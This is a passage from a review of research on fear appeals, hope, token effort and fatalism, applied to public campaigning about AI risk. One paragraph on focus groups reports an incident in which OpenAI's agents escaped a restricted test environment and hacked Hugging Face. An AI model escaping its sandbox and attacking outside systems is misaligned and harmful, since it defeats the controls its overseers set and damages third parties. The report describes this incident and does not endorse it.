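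The model helps identify what a warning lacks, but it is hard to disprove. It requires efficacy to be high enough relative to threat, and the two have no common unit, so when a frightening message fails, researchers can always conclude afterwards that efficacy was too low. A fair test has to vary threat and efficacy separately and check that the audience noticed.

The model also fits some dangers better than others. Researchers developed it mainly for health, where people can often remove much of their own risk by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. With AI, almost anyone can write to a politician, so self-efficacy may be high while response efficacy is doubtful. Whether the letter achieves anything depends on how many other people write, so collective efficacy matters too, and the original model does not treat it separately.

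### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

Witte and Mike Allen pooled 98 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000). Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weaker ones did, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.15. The most change came from combining strong fear with a strong message about efficacy. As the model predicts, strong fear with a weak efficacy message produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

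*Appealing to Fear*, a larger review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect of a fear appeal on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. An effect of that size means that the average person who saw the fear appeal scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The result is similar to that of the older review, whose correlations of 0.1 to 0.15 are equivalent to a d of about 0.2 to 0.3.

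Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but still had a positive effect on average without one. The team found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, and found that they worked better for one-time actions, such as having a screening test, than for things people must keep doing. That isn't encouraging for AI risk, where most of the useful work takes years.

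*Threatening Communication* (2013), by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and just six qualified.

Much of the disagreement is about which studies to count. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, so they would probably have found a large and common backfire. But much of their data concerns attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. A message without an efficacy statement is also a weak test of hopelessness, because people who read a frightening leaflet about smoking already know that they could stop. Peters and colleagues asked a question closer to Witte's, but six experiments are too few to settle much. Even if their results are right, they show only that fear without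 efficacy doesn't work, not that it does harm.

"Backfire" can also mean different things. Nadia's leaflet has backfired if it makes a neighbour less likely to attend the meeting than no leaflet at all. If it makes him slightly more likely to attend but also makes him avoid conversations about the dam, it has worked less well than it could have. The defensive responses that Witte and Allen discuss are compatible with either. Even if fear increases effort on average, a minority may still give up, which might matter if they include the people who would otherwise have organised the campaign.

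For ordinary fear appeals, then, the evidence favours the milder claim that fear works less well without efficacy. The harsher claim could still be true of people who have heard, and believe, that nothing will help. Very few of these experiments put people in that position, because few health campaigns describe a danger and say there is no remedy.

### Fear and hope in messages about AI

Research on messages about AI is much newer than research on health warnings. The experiments so far have measured only attitudes and intentions, so they can't show whether anyone later acted. A climate experiment in 63 countries, by contrast, also measured effort.

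Johanna Roniger ran an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, with funding from Lightspeed Grants. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One version focused on the risks, one added promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

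The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, it cut the share who called the risk of existential catastrophe "extremely low" to a third of its level in the control group, and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2 percent to 9 percent. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

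Roniger also asked about two policies. The first was a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. All three articles increased support for it over the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who reported more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article frightened people less, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by making them think that regulation would work. Fear and efficacy both helped, as one would expect from Witte's model.

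The other policy was a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was highest among people who read the frightening article, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support the pause. This makes sense if their hope came from reading that other people already had promising solutions, which would make a pause seem less necessary. An encouraging article can easily convince readers that a solution exists without convincing them that their own support is needed to bring it about.

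Both the frightening article and the hopeful one made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks in the next six months. Readers who felt strong fear or hope tended to be more interested in the subject, so there was no sign that frightened readers wanted to avoid it.

Roniger acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind, that she tested many things without firm hypotheses, and that she found it hard to choose the right statistical analysis. A commenter pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. She randomly assigned the articles, but not the feelings or beliefs people had while reading them, so the links from fear and perceived efficacy to policy support are less secure than the differences between groups. No group read that a catastrophe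 was coming and nothing could stop it, so the experiment provides hardly any evidence about fatalism.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly avoid talking to the public about extinction. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The paper names no outside client. In October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

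Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

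This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how much they moved people. The job messages finished first and the existential messages last, but both could have moved people quite a lot or hardly at all. The test also compared subjects rather than levels of fear, since messages about losing one's job or a chatbot harming a child are frightening too, so its results are compatible with Roniger's finding that fear helps. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat with political action. They didn't see a remedy they could pursue together, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

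Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction did badly because reminders of death make people defensive, few people have a feel for exponential growth, and an AI takeover resembles nothing in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. The claim about death looks weak. The listeners at the Harvard talk heard that everyone might die, and their estimates of the risk went up, although they had chosen to come. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also reached an enormous audience and, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, influenced public opinion. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that explanation is right, the unfamiliarity of a threat is a bigger obstacle than the reminder of death.

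Focus groups in July and August 2026 give that idea some support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the sessions, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about each part of a message as they listened. Engagious, a research firm, doesn't say how many people took part or name a client, but it calls its main script "pro-safety" and recommends a "compelling narrative" for guardrails, so the work was evidently meant to help a campaign.

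The July script argued that catastrophic risk should be taken seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the August sessions, more details came out about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risk no longer struck them as implausible fearmongering.

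Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. In August it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. Because the sessions were different, there was no control group and no numbers were published, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the Hugging Face story. The result is a reasonable hint that a real event can persuade people who aren't persuaded by an expert's forecast.

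More surprisingly, the July participants supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including a government testing regime and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. People can want protection from AI for ordinary reasons, such as concern for their children or their jobs. Someone trying to pass a law may therefore not need to convince the public that extinction is likely, and can avoid the risk of convincing them that it is inevitable.

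Some participants still doubted that the policies would work. Some liberals who liked the policies feared that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. A more frightening script would not have answered either worry, because both were about whether the rules would be enforced.

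## How anxiety produces token effort

Roniger's frightening article made people slightly more willing to read and talk about the risks from AI, but a person can do both for years without making a catastrophe any less likely. There are two main explanations for how anxious people could mistake this activity for a real attempt. They may swap the goal of preventing the disaster for the easier one of having tried, or do whatever makes them feel less afraid.

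### Swapping the goal

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trying to Try*, starts from a *Star Wars* scene in which Luke says he will try to raise his spaceship from a swamp with his mind, and his teacher, Yoda, tells him that there is no try, only doing or not doing. Yudkowsky used to think this was stupid, because no plan is certain to work, but he changed his mind after thinking about what a person is aiming at. If you set out to flip a switch, you make a plan for getting it flipped, knowing it may fail. If you set out to *try* to flip it, you only need a plan that might work, and you have reached your goal as soon as you have one.

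After that, Yudkowsky argues, almost any effort will do, because you can easily persuade yourself that a plan is the best one available even when it is hard to believe it will succeed. You can settle for the first plan you think of and, if necessary, invent a worse one to compare it with. "Available" comes to mean whatever you can spare without inconvenience. His example is someone who wants to try to make a million dollars. They buy their usual lunch, spend their last dollar on a lottery ticket, and congratulate themselves on using everything they had.

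Nadia could do all of this in one evening. She asks what she can do about the dam before bed, thinks of the petition, decides that it is better than standing in the road and shouting, and signs. Yudkowsky quotes a novel in which one character tells another to ask what needs to be done instead of what he could do. If Nadia asked that, she would see that she needs four votes, which might take many evenings to get.

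Some people who work on AI risk recommend giving up the word "try" for a few weeks and instead describing what one is actually doing, in as much detail as necessary. The description can be embarrassing. Someone who was "trying to solve a problem" may find that they had no plan and were just staring at the problem until enough time had passed to give up without losing face.

The same advice includes an explanation of why people stop early. Someone who means to do their best has to decide at every pause whether they have done enough, and part of them will argue that they have. People probably run further in a football match than when sprinting up and down an empty pitch, because during the match they are thinking about scoring.

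This is all plausible, but the evidence is personal experience and a film. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Use the Try Harder, Luke* (2008), is a joke conversation on the film set. The actor complains that Luke gives up after one attempt, although the ship had already started to rise. The director replies that people wouldn't try for five minutes even if the fate of humanity were at stake. But giving up quickly doesn't prove that an attempt was half-hearted. A commenter pointed out that whether Luke gave up too soon depends on what he had reason to believe. If he had waded in and heaved with his back, he might have lifted one end a little and rightly concluded that he couldn't lift the rest, even if a champion weightlifter told him otherwise.

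### Objections from readers

Stuart Armstrong objected to Yudkowsky's advice in a comment on the essay. He wrote that he had tried to become both a historian and a mathematician, and had succeeded only at mathematics. He could have given up sleep to become a historian, but he thought that would have been dumb. In his view, a superficial attempt is right when something is hard and not very important. This seems correct, and it doesn't make his history studies token effort, because he decided how much the goal was worth to him and noticed when he was failing.

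Nick Tarleton said that announcing "I will do X" feels dishonest when success is unlikely. Katja Grace added that it also sounds arrogant, so people have to say they are "trying" to show that they know their place, and may then forget to do more than try. Neither point undermines the main idea, since Nadia can tell everyone that her campaign will probably fail and still run it to win. But Grace's comment suggests how trying could replace succeeding as the aim, if people start by saying "trying" to be polite and slowly come to mean it.

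Another commenter, Alan Crowe, said that he tries things to gain information. He compared this to a rocket test in which the rocket may well blow up, but somebody is recording the data. Nadia's lost vote was useful in this way because it taught her about the irrigation water. An attempt that is almost sure to fail can therefore be serious if somebody is ready to learn from the failure. But this only works if people survive the failure, and Crowe's own example might not have met that condition. He thought Yudkowsky should start writing code for a general AI, and Richard Hollerith replied that playing around with such designs was the most likely way for humanity to go extinct.

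An anonymous commenter worried that people who ask only what needs to be done will arrive at an enormously difficult task, take bigger and bigger risks to accomplish it, and perhaps ruin their health. Yudkowsky invites this worry when he writes that the job may require three times your life savings, which "you must produce" or fail. Someone who took that literally could end up like the schemer who bets everything on one unlikely assumption. It is safer to ask what needs to happen and then which part of it you could bring about.

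Perhaps the most awkward comment for Yudkowsky's account came from someone who didn't recognise the behaviour. They said that when they don't want to do something, they never fool themselves into thinking they tried. Their mind comes up with clever reasons why the problem is too hard to be worth starting, and if those reasons convince them, they withdraw instead of making a token effort. If most people are like this commenter, Yudkowsky has described a minority's habit, but nobody in the discussion could tell whether that is so.

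### Doing what brings relief

In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky suggests that people want to have acted "defensibly", which sounds more like avoiding blame than relieving fear. He never discusses fear, so to explain why anxious people in particular would settle for token effort, we need to look at how the effort affects their anxiety.

Psychologists call it negative reinforcement when an act becomes more frequent because it ends something unpleasant. A person with a compulsion to wash their hands feels anxious, washes, and feels better. The relief makes them more likely to wash next time, whether or not their hands were dirty. Nadia may be in a similar loop. She lies awake worrying, gets up to share an article about dam failures, and finds that she can sleep. The next night she does it again. Her worry and the relief she gets from sharing can sustain this habit whatever the condition of the dam.

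Relief usually reflects greater safety, as when someone runs out of a burning building. But it misleads people when the danger hasn't changed, and this can easily happen with AI risk. A person who writes to a politician may feel calmer that evening, but they will probably never find out whether the letter made a catastrophe less likely. In the terms of Witte's model, they may be controlling their fear while appearing to control the danger. Denial also controls fear, but it is easier to notice because it involves no visible effort.

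The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Nadia's goal is now to be able to tell people she tried, she should stop once she can, and it should matter to her whether anyone is watching. If she wants relief, she should do more about the dam after a frightening headline and less after a good holiday or anything else that calms her, and she may repeat the same act for years. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Asking what needs to be done might help someone with the wrong goal, but it could make a frightened person more frightened.

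A campaigner for a pause in AI development has described how the anxiety itself felt like work. The campaigner felt an impulse to keep the danger in mind at all times, and half hoped that refusing to live a normal life was a way of fighting it. They now call this hope delusional. Constant urgency is unpleasant, so relief alone doesn't explain why people hold on to it. The campaigner suspects they do so for fear that they would stop fighting if they let it go. If so, the urgency may be protecting them from the worse feeling of having abandoned everyone.

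According to the same campaigner, urgency also leads people to choose worse projects. Volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and need years of cooperation. They prefer to imagine that one post or video they could make alone in a few days will spread everywhere and change people's minds. A reader objected that somebody should be planning for a disaster that could come within three years. The reply was to ask whether these people were really doing that or were panicking and talking themselves out of anything slow. A quick project can be a serious attempt if the person chose it because time is short, but a panicking person will probably give the same reason.

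*What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, an essay about AI risk, gives another reason not to treat the problem as a sprint. Its author thinks that people have a poor idea of how to make AI safe, so the best chance lies mostly in building lasting abilities. The author would still do the obvious experiments, but mostly without burning people out. This argument doesn't depend much on how soon the danger will arrive.

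### Stopping after one step

Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, gave the name **single-action bias** to the tendency to respond to a threat with one protective step and then stop. Her explanation was that the first step removes the worry even when much of the danger remains, so people have less reason to do anything else. Her best-known example is of American farmers in the 1990s who were worried about climate change. They could change how they grew their crops, change how they sold them, or support government action. Farmers who did one of these things rarely did another.

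The farmers' behaviour has other explanations. A farmer who has switched to a hardier crop has less to lose from a drought, and so less need to do anything else. Others may not have had the money for a second step. To show that relief was responsible, researchers would have to measure the farmers' worry before and after the first step, and show that a second step was still worth taking.

**Moral licensing** is a similar idea about guilt and self-respect. People who have recently done something good may feel entitled to do less good afterwards. In 2015, Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.31, about as large as that of a fear appeal. But in 2014 the same researchers had reported three failed attempts to replicate a well-known set of experiments on it. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the pooled studies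 to correct for positive results being more likely to be published. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. Moral licensing may still happen to some people in some situations, but the evidence is too weak to support a theory of why people don't work harder on catastrophic risks.

Campaigners often count on the opposite effect, in which a small first step leads to bigger ones. PauseAI's list of easy actions makes sense only if some people who write a letter go on to do more.

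### The 63-country experiment

An experiment on climate change produced almost the pattern one would expect from token effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions proposed by experts, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Another had people write a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, and a third told them that 99 percent of climate scientists agree about climate change. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

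Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. The last task required some work. Participants could look through pages of 60 numbers and pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for each completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked.

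The most successful interventions had these effects compared with the control group:

| Outcome | Most successful intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close to home | 2.3% higher |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future adult | 2.6% higher |
| Willingness to share the tip | Doom and gloom message | 12.1% higher |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

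The frightening doom message did more than any other intervention to make people willing to spread information, but it was also among the roughly half of interventions that reduced tree planting.

Impatience could also explain the drop in trees. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and the trees came at the end of a survey that people expected to take about 15 minutes, so some had probably run out of patience by then. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent on each intervention, five of the 11 appeared to *increase* tree planting, but the doom message wasn't one of them. Some of the reductions remained after the adjustment, but the researchers don't say whether the doom message's reduction was among them. The adjustment also can't settle the question, because people who spend longer on a text may differ in other ways,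 such as being more conscientious.

Vlasceanu and colleagues discuss two explanations that have more to do with token effort. One is that people who had already supported policies or agreed to share the tip felt they had done their part, which would be a case of moral licensing or the single-action bias. The evidence against this is that people who were willing to share the tip planted more trees than people who weren't, in every one of the 12 groups. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who cares a lot about the climate will tend to do more of everything. Sharers could therefore plant more trees than non-sharers even if sharing had made each of them plant slightly fewer.

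The other explanation is that a vivid account of the danger made a few trees seem pointless, as the theory of learned helplessness might suggest. This would be closer to withdrawal than to token effort. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

It also isn't obvious that sharing the tip was the token act and tree planting the serious one. Under the researchers' assumptions, eight fully grown trees would absorb 80 to 320 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. A person who persuaded several friends to eat less meat might do as much good. The experiment shows that fear can increase an easy action without increasing a harder one, but it can't show that people chose the easy action without caring whether it worked.

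### The same message with a different task

After the survey, some participants in six countries did a further task. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) report the results for 3,055 of them in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*. These participants had read the same interventions, including the doom message, so the results can't be due to a different kind of message.

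Participants first clicked boxes on a screen as fast as they could for ten seconds to establish their maximum speed. They then made 24 choices between resting, which earned a small donation to charity, and clicking at 50 to 95 percent of that speed for a larger one. In half of the choices the money went to a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that provides food to prevent starvation. Resting also took ten seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by resting.

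People in the control group worked slightly more for the food charity. This preference disappeared among those who had read the doom message, whose choices favoured the climate charity by about 3 percentage points more than the control group's did. This looks like the reverse of the result with the trees.

This result is weak, though. The p-value was 0.036, and the researchers tested 11 interventions without setting a stricter threshold for each. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43 percent chance of at least one significant result. Four were significant in the main analysis, so they are unlikely to all be flukes, but any one of them could be. The doom message also had no clear effect on a second measure, which used a mathematical model to estimate how much effort put each person off. Cutler and colleagues base their main conclusions on two other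 interventions, one that made climate change feel close to home and one that presented climate action as patriotic.

The 3 points are also a difference between the charities, so the result would look the same whether people who had read the doom message worked harder for the climate or less hard for the hungry.

How the researchers selected participants matters even more for a study of giving up. Of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, almost half are missing from the analysis. The researchers removed 1,924 of them for failing to make a choice in time on more than a fifth of the trials. This is a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it could also have removed people whom the doom message had left feeling that nothing was worth the bother. Cutler and colleagues think these exclusions may help explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

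They found that the interventions' effects on tree planting did not hold up after they controlled for time, while the effects on clicking did. Since the longest interventions also did worst, lost time is the best single explanation for the drop in trees planted. There is therefore only poor evidence that frightening messages reduce people's willingness to work for the climate, or that they increase it.

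Outside a laboratory, however, stopping early nearly always saves time. A volunteer who gives up on a dull campaign gets their evenings back. The tree task was the more realistic of the two in this respect, because people who stopped planting trees could leave the survey.

Neither team measured whether anxiety relief caused people's choices. To test that, researchers could frighten all the participants, give half of them an easy but useless task, and measure everyone's anxiety before and after. They would then offer everyone a harder task that is useful. If the relief account is right, the people who did the useless task should be calmer and do less of the useful one, and those whose anxiety fell the most should do the least.

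### Signs of token effort

Without such an experiment, people have to judge from what they can see, and the size of a contribution is a bad guide to whether it is serious. Suppose that Nadia's neighbour Omar has two small children and one free hour a week. He finds out that one of the councillors who voted against lowering the reservoir owns an orchard, rings her to ask what would change her mind, and passes the answer on to Nadia. His contribution is small and will probably come to nothing, but it is serious, and somebody else could achieve less by posting about the dam for 20 hours a week.

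One sign of token effort is that the person can't say what is supposed to happen next. They often say they are "raising awareness" but can't say whose awareness matters. Omar, by contrast, can explain that the councillor might tell him her price, and that Nadia could take it to the next meeting. Arel (2022) warns in *How to Actually Succeed* that it is easy to feel you are trying when you have no chance of succeeding. He recommends testing a plan's assumptions and working out the single most important next step.

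If someone is serious, news about the plan, such as word that a letter had no effect, should change their effort at least as much as a frightening headline does.

The options a person has rejected can be revealing too. Everyone has limits. Omar is right not to neglect his children, and he can say what he has ruled out and why. It is more suspicious when someone's best plan is always the most comfortable one and they have compared it only with things nobody would seriously do.

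People also differ in how they report on their work. A list of hours spent and articles shared may be accurate, but it would look the same if nobody had read the articles. Nadia can report that she has two votes and needs two more. If she still has two in six months, she will know something is wrong.

All of these signs can mislead. They follow from the two explanations above, and nobody has checked how well they identify token effort in practice. A clever person can learn to talk about next steps and measurable results without meaning it, and a sincere beginner may explain their plan badly. The signs are least reliable for research, where good people can go years without a result. An outsider can still ask what a researcher expected to find, and whether they have ever dropped an idea because it didn't work.

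## Whether people who expect catastrophe do less about it

The experiments on fear and effort lasted a few minutes or an hour, but surveys reach people who have lived with a threat for years. Researchers have surveyed the public about nuclear war since 1945. In surveys, people who think a catastrophe is likely, or who worry about it a lot, tend to do as much about it as other people or somewhat more. This conflicts with the 2023 comment, which implies that people who expect the worst should do the least. People who think nothing can be done do tend to do less.

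### Nuclear war

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Some 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides. Yet most people had never written to a politician about the issue, signed a petition or given money to a campaign.

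Fiske disagreed with some psychologists who thought that the public must be suppressing its terror. Most people said they seldom thought about nuclear war, and most people do very little about any political issue. Most of them had never been active, so their inaction wasn't a withdrawal. She warned that researchers who care deeply about a threat can easily assume that everyone else does too, and then have to explain why nobody shows it.

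Teenagers don't seem to have despaired either. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* (Diamond and Bachman, 1986) draws on ten years of surveys of American students in their last year of school. As awareness of the threat grew, students tended to decide that nuclear war wasn't an imminent problem rather than become more fatalistic. Diamond and Bachman concluded that campaigners might do better to argue that war could come soon than to describe how much it would destroy.

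To see what makes people act, it helps to look at the few who did. In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war. Their results, together with the others in Fiske's review, give this picture:

| | Ordinary citizen | Antinuclear activist | Survivalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war? | Fairly unlikely within ten years | Likelier than others think, in some studies | Relatively likely |
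| Can citizens prevent it? | No | Yes | No |
| Could I survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| Worry | Seldom | More than others, in some studies | Little |
| Action | None | Letters, donations, campaigning | Shelters, stored food, evacuation plans |

The activists and survivalists in Tyler and McGraw's study both thought war was fairly likely, and each group took the kind of action it thought would work. Ordinary citizens thought neither kind would work, and they did neither. Another study in Fiske's review found that people were more likely to intend to join antinuclear activity if they thought war would be terrible and likely, and if they believed in political action and in their own ability to take part.

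The survivalists were fatalists about the war, but they still worked hard to prepare for it. Nadia might have a neighbour who is sure the council will never lower the reservoir, and who spends his weekends building a house on the hill. He is making a serious attempt to save his family but no attempt to save the town. If AI caused human extinction, no such refuge would save anyone's family.

Fatalists weren't especially frightened. In early survey work that Fiske describes, Scott Hamilton and colleagues sorted people by their outlook on nuclear war. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" thought war was very likely and that people should therefore enjoy themselves now, and they were only moderately anxious. "Disarmists", who supported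 disarmament, were the most anxious.

The hedonists' attitude may show up in national saving rates. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 wealthy countries from 1981 to 1984. Where 10 percent more of the population thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving. The finding is useful because it concerns what people did with their money, whereas most surveys rely on what people say they did. But 20 countries is a small sample, and countries differ in many ways that are hard to allow for. Lower saving also doesn't show that people did less to prevent war, since a person could give up on their own future and still campaign hard against war.

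The television film *The Day After* let researchers study how people respond when a whole country thinks about catastrophe at once. The many studies in Fiske's review found that the film had no measurable effect on what people wanted done about nuclear weapons, despite its reputation for influencing public opinion. Afterwards, people reported more hopelessness and less desire to survive a nuclear war, whether or not they had watched it. The White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters. But some people phoned antinuclear groups, mainly for information, so the added hopelessness evidently didn't stop everyone from taking an interest.

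Fiske argued that doing nothing wasn't irrational if people were right that one citizen's activism would make no difference. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, also traced inaction to the sense that individual action doesn't matter. They thought that teaching people about the danger would probably fail unless it also gave them a sense of efficacy. By expected value, though, even a tiny chance of preventing a nuclear war could be worth a few evenings of activism.

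Few researchers have followed up the comparison between activists and everyone else. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 22 percent used representative samples of the general population, and only nine articles, or 4 percent, studied activists. So the clearest evidence on how people who act differ from those who don't is more than 40 years old.

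### Climate anxiety and climate action

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a climate survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey covered thoughts and feelings, so it can't show whether those who agreed did less about climate change. Some may also have agreed with the statement to express anger at governments, without believing that every effort is useless.

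Adam Mayer and Keith Smith came closer to measuring fatalism in 2019, when they found that people in several countries who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. This is consistent with fatalism leading to inaction, but it could also be that people who dislike paying use fatalism to justify not doing so.

Most of the other research is about anxiety. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pools 60 results from 20 studies. The average correlation between anxiety and action was r = 0.24, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect positive correlation. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the more anxious half of such a sample has about a 58 percent chance of also being in the more active half, compared with 50 percent if there were no connection.

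The correlation was higher for public behaviour, such as activism, than for private behaviour, such as recycling (0.36 against 0.22). However, the researchers counted support for a policy as public behaviour, and this can be as easy as ticking a box. The gap was smaller in studies that adjusted for other differences between people.

The studies' results vary so much that the true correlation in a new group of people could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61. In some groups, then, the more anxious people may well do less. An average can also hide opposite reactions within one group. In an experiment described in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, fear made women more active on nuclear arms and men less active.

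The stated total of 34,206 participants looks too high. The largest sample had 2,080 people and the median was 476. If those figures describe the 20 studies, the total can't be more than about 24,000. The researchers may have counted people again whenever a study supplied more than one result. This wouldn't change the average correlation much, but it would mean the evidence comes from fewer people than the stated total.

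Carbon Brief's *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, republished by Eco-Business, describes a larger analysis with a similar result. Clara Kühner and colleagues (2025) examined 94 studies with 170,000 participants in 27 countries and found that people with more climate anxiety reported lower wellbeing and more climate action.

These results are evidence against the idea that worried people generally do nothing. They are weaker evidence about people who expect disaster, because expecting disaster is different from being anxious about it. The altruistic fatalists of the 1980s, for example, would have scored low on an anxiety scale even though they thought war was quite possible.

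Perhaps anxiety helps up to a point and then paralyses people. To test this, researchers fit a curve,

action = a + b × anxiety + c × anxiety²

and see whether c is negative, which bends the curve downwards. *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* (2026) replicated earlier studies that had found such a bend, with c = −0.02. The curve fitted better than a straight line.

A negative c doesn't prove that very anxious people do less than moderately anxious people. The curve peaks where anxiety equals −b/(2c), and if that is near the top of the scale, action levels off and hardly anyone is past the peak. Even if action does fall, despair may not be the reason. Climate anxiety scales often include questions about whether worry interferes with work or daily life. People who are struggling to get through the day will probably go to fewer protests, whatever they think the protests could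 achieve.

### Fear and dread

Fear and dread may go with opposite behaviour, even though in ordinary speech dread is just strong fear. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release from Anglia Ruskin University, describes a study, led by Sarah Gradidge, of 418 people in the UK. Participants rated ten emotions, including fear and dread, and said how much they supported policies such as higher taxes on fossil fuels. Support was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread.

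Gradidge and colleagues define dread as intense, overwhelming fear with a sense that the feared thing is inevitable. Dread in this sense already includes some fatalism, and people who feel that something is bound to happen are, unsurprisingly, unenthusiastic about paying to prevent it.

But participants rated how they felt at that moment, whatever the reason, rather than how they felt about the climate, so someone could have scored high on dread because of a hospital appointment. This makes it harder to explain the result by saying that dread of climate change makes people feel powerless. The study also tested ten emotions against three outcomes (belief in climate change, willingness to act and support for policies), and one or two of those 30 links could easily look significant by chance. The press release doesn't give the size of either association, and supporting a tax in a questionnaire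 takes much less effort than campaigning for one.

The distinction is older and probably sound. According to Powell's thesis on nuclear despair, Diamond and Bachman found that "nuclear anxiety" was two things, *nuclear concern* (worrying often about nuclear war) and *nuclear despair* (expecting annihilation). Students' answers about the two followed different patterns.

Many questionnaires mix despair with urgency. Kause and colleagues describe a 1991 scale of nuclear anxiety with separate parts for despair, urgency and denial. The despair questions covered hopelessness and powerlessness, while the urgency questions covered willingness to make large sacrifices to remove the threat. Combining these into a single score could give the same result for someone who has given up and someone who urgently wants to act. If climate scales have a similar problem, that would help explain why the studies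 disagree so much.

### Expecting the end of the world

Believing that the end is near might seem the perfect excuse to do nothing. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues that tested this. They asked 1,409 American adults about five separate beliefs:

- how soon the world will end
- whether humans will cause it
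- whether a god or other supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control they have over it
- whether it will be good or bad.

Nearly one in three participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant then read about one global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, and said how severe it was and whether they would support extreme measures against it. These included martial law and spending a huge share of the national budget.

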